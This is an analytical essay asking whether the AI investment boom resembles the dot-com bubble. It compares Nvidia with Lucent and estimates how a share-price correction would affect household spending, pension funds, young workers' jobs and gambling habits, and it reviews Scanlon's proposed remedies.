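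The stock market offers evidence for both sides. James (2025) reported that Henry Blodget, a star technology analyst of the dot-com era, sees "striking parallels" and thinks companies like Nvidia have pushed the market close to its dot-com peak. The Irish Times' *Silicon Valley and the AI boom called* (2025) found that loss-making small companies were outperforming profitable ones, as they did in the 1990s. But Mark Marex told Interactive Brokers that nearly all members of the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, are now profitable, while many were not in the late 1990s.

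Profits are a good reason to doubt the comparison with the dot-com years, but a building boom makes them look better than they are. Nvidia books its profits years before its customers finish recording the cost of the chips, so total profits look best while spending is still rising.

The borrowers are also different. Persson of the investment firm Nuveen recalled in Fortune (2026) that most companies that issued bonds in the dot-com years had no free cash flow, and some had no revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had plenty of free cash flow until their capital spending jumped in 2026. The dot-com comparison fits Oracle, CoreWeave and OpenAI better, since they need outside money to keep building. New local phone companies also needed outside money in 2001. Tunguz writes that they could raise billions of dollars in January and nothing by April, and that 47 of them went bankrupt between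 2000 and 2003. Lenders to AI companies had become much more cautious by September 2026, but they were still lending.

Lucent, the telecom equipment maker that people most often compare with Nvidia, committed $8.1 billion to financing its customers, or about 24% of its annual revenue, according to Tunguz, an investor. He also describes the whole amount as money that Lucent lent, though customers may not have drawn all of it. One of those customers, WinStar, went bankrupt after Lucent refused it a final $90 million, and Lucent wrote off $700 million.

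Lucent set aside a total of $3.5 billion for bad customer loans in 2001 and 2002. The lost sales were far more damaging. Lucent's revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, though part of that fall came from divisions it had spun off.

Tunguz put Nvidia's exposure at 67% of its revenue in 2025, but he counted the full $100 billion that Nvidia had planned to invest in OpenAI. Nvidia's eventual $30 billion investment and its $105 billion guarantee in Ohio total about 29% of a year's revenue at the latest rate, still slightly more than Lucent's share. Nvidia can bear this exposure far more easily, since the entire guarantee is less than two quarters of its recent profit, whereas Lucent's operations brought in only about $300 million of cash in 2000. Regulators also accused Lucent of manipulating more than $1.1 billion of revenue, and Tunguz found no evidence of anything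 similar at Nvidia. But Nvidia, like Lucent, would probably lose more from lost orders than from unpaid bills.

The comparison is weakest on unused capacity. Telecom companies laid more than 80 million miles of fiber, encouraged by WorldCom's inflated claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of that fiber was still unused, according to Fortune (2025). By contrast, Microsoft and Amazon said in 2025 that they were short of AI capacity.

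However, chips can be busy without being profitable. A lab that spends two dollars for every dollar it takes in can keep a data center full as long as investors cover the difference. Nvidia has also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032, so CoreWeave could sell all its capacity without finding enough outside customers.

Fiber-optic cable that nobody needed in 2001 could still carry internet traffic many years later, and new owners could buy it cheaply from bankrupt companies. Chips left idle for four years would be worth very little, although the buildings and power connections around them would keep much more of their value. Lenders who relied on the chips could therefore recover less than the telecom lenders did. But a chip glut might end sooner than the fiber glut did, because companies would have to replace chips long before cable.

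## What a correction could mean for households and markets

If the boom is a bubble, households need to know how fast and how far it would shrink. Soltys reports that Scanlon said in October 2026 that the consensus was that it would deflate slowly, because so much money and so many participants are involved. Soltys doesn't report whether Scanlon agrees, how long that would take, or how far prices would fall.

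Her other remarks suggest that she agrees only in part. In the same interview, she said the US economy "definitely has a cold right now" and that the rest of the world would catch it. She had been gloomier in December 2025. In *No one is happy in the casino economy*, a republished version of "Everyone is Gambling and No One is Happy", Scanlon (2025) argued that a bust becomes dangerous when it involves debt. She thought the dot-com crash was simpler because it was mainly a fall in share prices, but this overlooks the telecom companies' debts. She noted that Applied Digital, a data center developer, had to offer a 10% yield to sell its bonds. She probably thinks a slow deflation is likely only if lenders stay calm.

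It isn't clear that a consensus exists. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* cites an October 2025 Bank of America survey in which 54% of fund managers thought AI stocks were in a bubble and 38% did not. The survey was a year old by the time of Scanlon's interview, and those figures don't show how the managers expected a bubble to end. *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which nearly 55% of Americans were "very concerned" about the financial threat of an AI bubble.

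### Would so many investors slow the fall?

Soltys only briefly explains why a deflation could be slow, but the reasoning is easy to expand. A pension fund with a large stake in AI companies can't sell it all in a day without driving down the price it gets. And while some investors need cash this month, others put part of every paycheck into an index fund and keep buying through a fall. The podcast The Deep View compares the boom to bubble wrap, in which some parts may pop while others deflate.

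Wide ownership can slow a market fall only if investors behave differently from one another. If millions of people own the same few companies through similar funds, they may all want to sell in the same week, and wide ownership then spreads the losses without slowing the fall.

In *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) describe how investment funds could deepen a fall in technology shares. Most euro area investors who own the big American technology companies do so through funds. When customers withdraw money after a sharp fall, a fund has to sell assets, starting with those that are easiest to sell. If the withdrawals continue, it must also sell distressed assets, which lowers prices further and prompts more withdrawals.

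The five economists, who give their own views and not the bank's, write that "a correction of current stock market valuations is likely". They expect one even if AI succeeds and investors are perfectly rational. While only a few companies use a new technology, investors can protect themselves against its failure by owning other things. Once the whole economy relies on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return for holding shares. A standard formula shows what that does to a share's price:

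price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and its dividend grows by 3% a year. If investors require a return of 7%, the share is worth $125. If they require 8%, it is worth $100, a fall of 20% even without bad news about the company. The dividend would have to be 25% higher to keep the share at $125. Overconfident investors would make the fall larger.

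Scanlon doesn't predict how fast prices would fall, and she accepts that they could eventually rise far above today's level, so her post doesn't rule out a slow decline. But it undermines the main reason for expecting one, and she warns that governments and central banks have less room to cushion a fall than they had after the dot-com bust.

A slow fall can also be large. A market that loses 2% a month for thirty months ends up 45% lower, which is close to what happened to the S&P 500 between 2000 and 2002.

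### October 2026 and Anthropic's first weeks

Technology shares fell in the month Scanlon gave the interview. *The AI Builders Sank. Oil, Pills and Groceries Rallied* (Sterling, 2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 4.5% in the week to 16 October, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 0.7%. Chip and server sellers had one of their worst weeks of the year, and oil producers, drugmakers and grocery suppliers had one of their best.

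Veiga (2026), in *Wall Street stocks sink as tech sell-off rattles markets*, linked the fall to worries about AI spending and inflation. A jump in oil prices also unsettled traders on the Friday, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026). Stocks then recovered for a few days before dropping again on 22 October (*Nasdaq Pulls Back Sharply As AI Concerns Resurface*, 2026). On 30 October the Nasdaq had its biggest one-day percentage fall since early June, according to Times of Oman's *Wall Street tumbles as AI spending concerns trigger tech selloff* (2026).

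The first of these falls looked like a slow deflation, because some of the money leaving AI shares apparently went into other shares. Someone with a broad index fund lost much less than someone who owned only chipmakers. But a fast crash could begin the same way, and investors can't tell from a few bad days which one is happening.

Some commentators saw the start of something worse. In *Economist Dean Baker explains why AI Bubble is starting to POP!*, Graham and Janis (2026) interviewed Baker about signs that the boom was faltering. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) described major investors moving money to protect themselves. Such caution could slow a fall, since investors who have already reduced their risk have less reason to panic.

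Anthropic's listing suggests that investors still wanted to buy AI stocks. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, and the price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above that price, Fortune reported.

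At those prices, Anthropic's value rose by at least $670 billion in less than two weeks. But the company had sold only about 5% of its shares, and when so few are available to trade, modest buying or selling can move the price a lot. The swings are better evidence that investors disagree about Anthropic's value than that they expect a crash.

### What a fall in share prices would do to spending

Households spend less when their shares lose value. Economists often estimate that people cut their yearly spending by 3 to 5 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. American households owned roughly $50 trillion of shares and mutual funds in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's accounts, and the total is probably higher now because prices have risen since then.

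| Fall in share prices | Household loss | Spending cut at 3 cents per dollar | Spending cut at 5 cents per dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | $10 trillion | $300 billion | $500 billion |
| 40% | $20 trillion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

US GDP is a little over $30 trillion. If households cut spending by 3 cents for every dollar of stock wealth they lose, a 20% fall in stock prices would reduce spending by about 1% of GDP, and a 40% fall would reduce it by about 2%.

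Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash on the dot-com scale would cost American households more than $20 trillion. Consumption growth would fall by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points, before counting any lost investment. Her figures imply that households would cut spending by nearly 4 cents for each dollar of wealth lost. Her results match the table mainly because both rest on similar assumptions.

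The effect on growth would depend heavily on how fast the correction happened. If households lost $20 trillion in a few months and soon cut their spending by $600 billion, an economy growing at 2% would stop growing. If the same loss took three years, it would reduce growth by about two thirds of a percentage point each year, which would be painful but would not necessarily cause a recession.

The richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of the shares, so they would bear most of the direct loss, but their spending affects everyone else. In February 2026, Scanlon and the YouTuber Hank Green listed spending by the wealthy among the reasons the economy hadn't crashed, according to *Why the Economy Hasn't Crashed Yet* (2026), Xevol's summary of their conversation.

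Andersson and colleagues found that euro area households also have around €440 billion in American technology shares, often without realizing how concentrated their funds are. A 20% fall would cost them €88 billion. If they cut spending by 3 cents for each euro lost, the total cut would be less than €3 billion, which is tiny in an economy of more than €15 trillion. The danger to Europe comes mostly from forced selling by funds and from European shares falling along with American ones.

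### Losses on loans

Pension funds and insurers in the euro area have about as much invested in the seven largest American technology companies as households do, according to *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts*. Pension funds and insurers also lend to AI companies, often through private credit funds, and the European Central Bank has warned that this lending could threaten them if it keeps growing quickly, the Financial Times reported in *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

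A pension fund with 40% of its money in shares and 5% in private loans to AI companies would lose 8% of its assets if shares fell 20%, and 1% if the loans lost 20% of their value. For most savers the loans are therefore the smaller risk, although both losses could happen at the same time.

The type of retirement plan determines who bears the loss. In a traditional pension with a promised income, the employer has to make up the shortfall, or taxpayers do if the employer is a government. In an individual retirement account, the worker has less money. With an annuity, the insurer's capital absorbs losses before customers lose anything.

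Loan losses are also likely to emerge slowly. Insurers seldom have to sell in a hurry, and private loans rarely trade, so a fund can take months to admit that a borrower won't repay. The slow-deflation forecast is most convincing here, but savers could believe for some time that they still had money they had already lost.

### Jobs, especially for young people

People who own no stock could still lose their jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). If all those workers became unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

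If the largest technology companies cut their $800 billion of yearly capital spending by a quarter, and half of the lost spending would have gone on imports, American output would fall by $100 billion. A 20% fall in share prices would reduce consumer spending by three times as much, so most job losses would probably come in restaurants, shops and other businesses with wealthy customers.

Scanlon worries particularly about young workers. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026) report in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education* that unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 27 reached 5.3%. In *The Young Jobs Abyss Is the Biggest Risk We Face*, Ratigan (2026) describes Stanford research on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed workers of similar age. Most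 of the gap came from employers hiring fewer beginners, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy.

The Economist estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000. Burgess (2026) used this estimate in *Young people should be optimistic about AI* to argue against pessimism. But the total can rise without helping every job seeker. A new job for an electrician at a data center, for example, doesn't help a graduate who hoped to write software.

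A correction could remove many of the new jobs without bringing back the old ones, because companies would keep the AI tools they already use. Data centers with spare capacity might also rent it out more cheaply. Employers tend to stop hiring before they fire people, which is hardest on those looking for a first job. Young people with few shares would lose little wealth and could later buy shares at lower prices, but only if they had wages to invest.

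### Why people who feel shut out might gamble

In an August 2025 essay, Scanlon argued that people who can't share in the boom buy memecoins and mystery boxes to feel part of it. In her December essay, she explains why. Housing, healthcare, childcare and education have become more expensive, partly because of Baumol's cost disease. A nurse can't treat many more patients an hour than decades ago, but hospitals must still raise pay to compete with industries that have become more productive. In Scanlon's account, families who are short of money and overloaded with information stop trusting institutions and become easier to exploit. Gambling looks rational to them because hard work no longer seems to be rewarded.

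For example, a renter might have $2,000 and need $40,000 for a house deposit. Saving $2,000 a year would take another 19 years. A bet with a 4% chance of turning the $2,000 into $40,000 returns only $1,600 on average, but someone who expects never to save enough may still think the chance is worth the money.

Zeigler's data from Epsilon Theory offer little support for this argument because they count news stories rather than measure what people do. He himself calls the supposed sequence, in which stories about exclusion give way to stories about speculation, "a media engagement playbook". Media outlets following such a playbook could produce that sequence even if nobody's behavior had changed.

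The share of people under 25 with investment accounts has risen sixfold in a decade, according to a Boston Globe article excerpted in Dreier Roundtable's *Young people and crypto* (2025). Half of Gen Z investors trade stocks at least weekly, and a fifth invest only in crypto. These numbers fit Scanlon's account of speculation better than her account of exclusion, because far more young people can now buy shares. Many may have too little money for ordinary investing to change their lives, but that is a narrower complaint than exclusion.

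Gambling has also become much easier. Thirty-eight states and Washington, DC, allow some form of sports betting, up from one state in 2018, and The Next Web's *The American dream is 'very dead' for young Americans* points out that this expansion may partly explain the industry's record revenue. Fortune (2025) noted that young men gamble a lot and are also the most likely to be out of work and education, but this doesn't show that one causes the other.

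Scanlon's June 2025 essay *Gamblemerica* complicates her argument. In it, she put much of the blame on betting apps that exploit overconfidence and on states that wanted the tax revenue. Her main example is Kyle, who had a job when he won thousands of dollars betting on sports. The wins made him so confident that he argued with his boss and got fired, then lost thousands more, so in his case gambling led to exclusion. The historian Jonathan Cohen told her that about 3% of bettors supply more than 80% of the revenue, so the industry's growth is a poor measure of how a generation feels.

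Whatever the cause, these habits would make a correction worse for some young people. Crypto has often fallen along with technology shares, so investors who own only those two would have little protection.

### Her remedies

In December Scanlon proposed ways to relieve the strain on households, but none that would deflate a bubble safely. She would make healthcare and education affordable again, much as governments once did through public schools, libraries and cheap state universities. That would be expensive, and a market crash would reduce the tax revenue to pay for it.

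Scanlon would also restrict businesses that profit from confusion, banning prediction markets on elections and regulating online casinos. This should cost governments less than revenue forecasts suggest. Kansas expected about $100 million a year from sports betting but collected $12 million in 2023, according to her June essay. Support for action may be broader than it looks. Edelstein (2026) reported in *The Gamblification Of Everything Is Here, And Nobody's Doing Much About It* that Scanlon, Cohen and the head of a betting company largely agreed about the spread of gambling at a June 2026 webinar.

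Her other December proposal was to give people visible benefits from AI, such as cheaper healthcare through better diagnostic tools. She says most people now associate AI with higher electricity bills and a threat to their jobs. In October 2026 she returned to the idea of AI as a complement to workers, which Soltys connected with holding the leading AI companies accountable. He doesn't say whether she meant accountability for safety, jobs or their finances. Clearer disclosure of who has lent money to data centers would help savers most in a correction, but he doesn't report her proposing it.

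Employers will largely decide whether AI complements young workers. One company may use it to help a junior analyst do harder work, while another buys the same software and hires no junior analysts. Describing AI differently won't change that choice unless training beginners is also profitable. If it were, the 19% employment gap that the Stanford researchers found should start to close.
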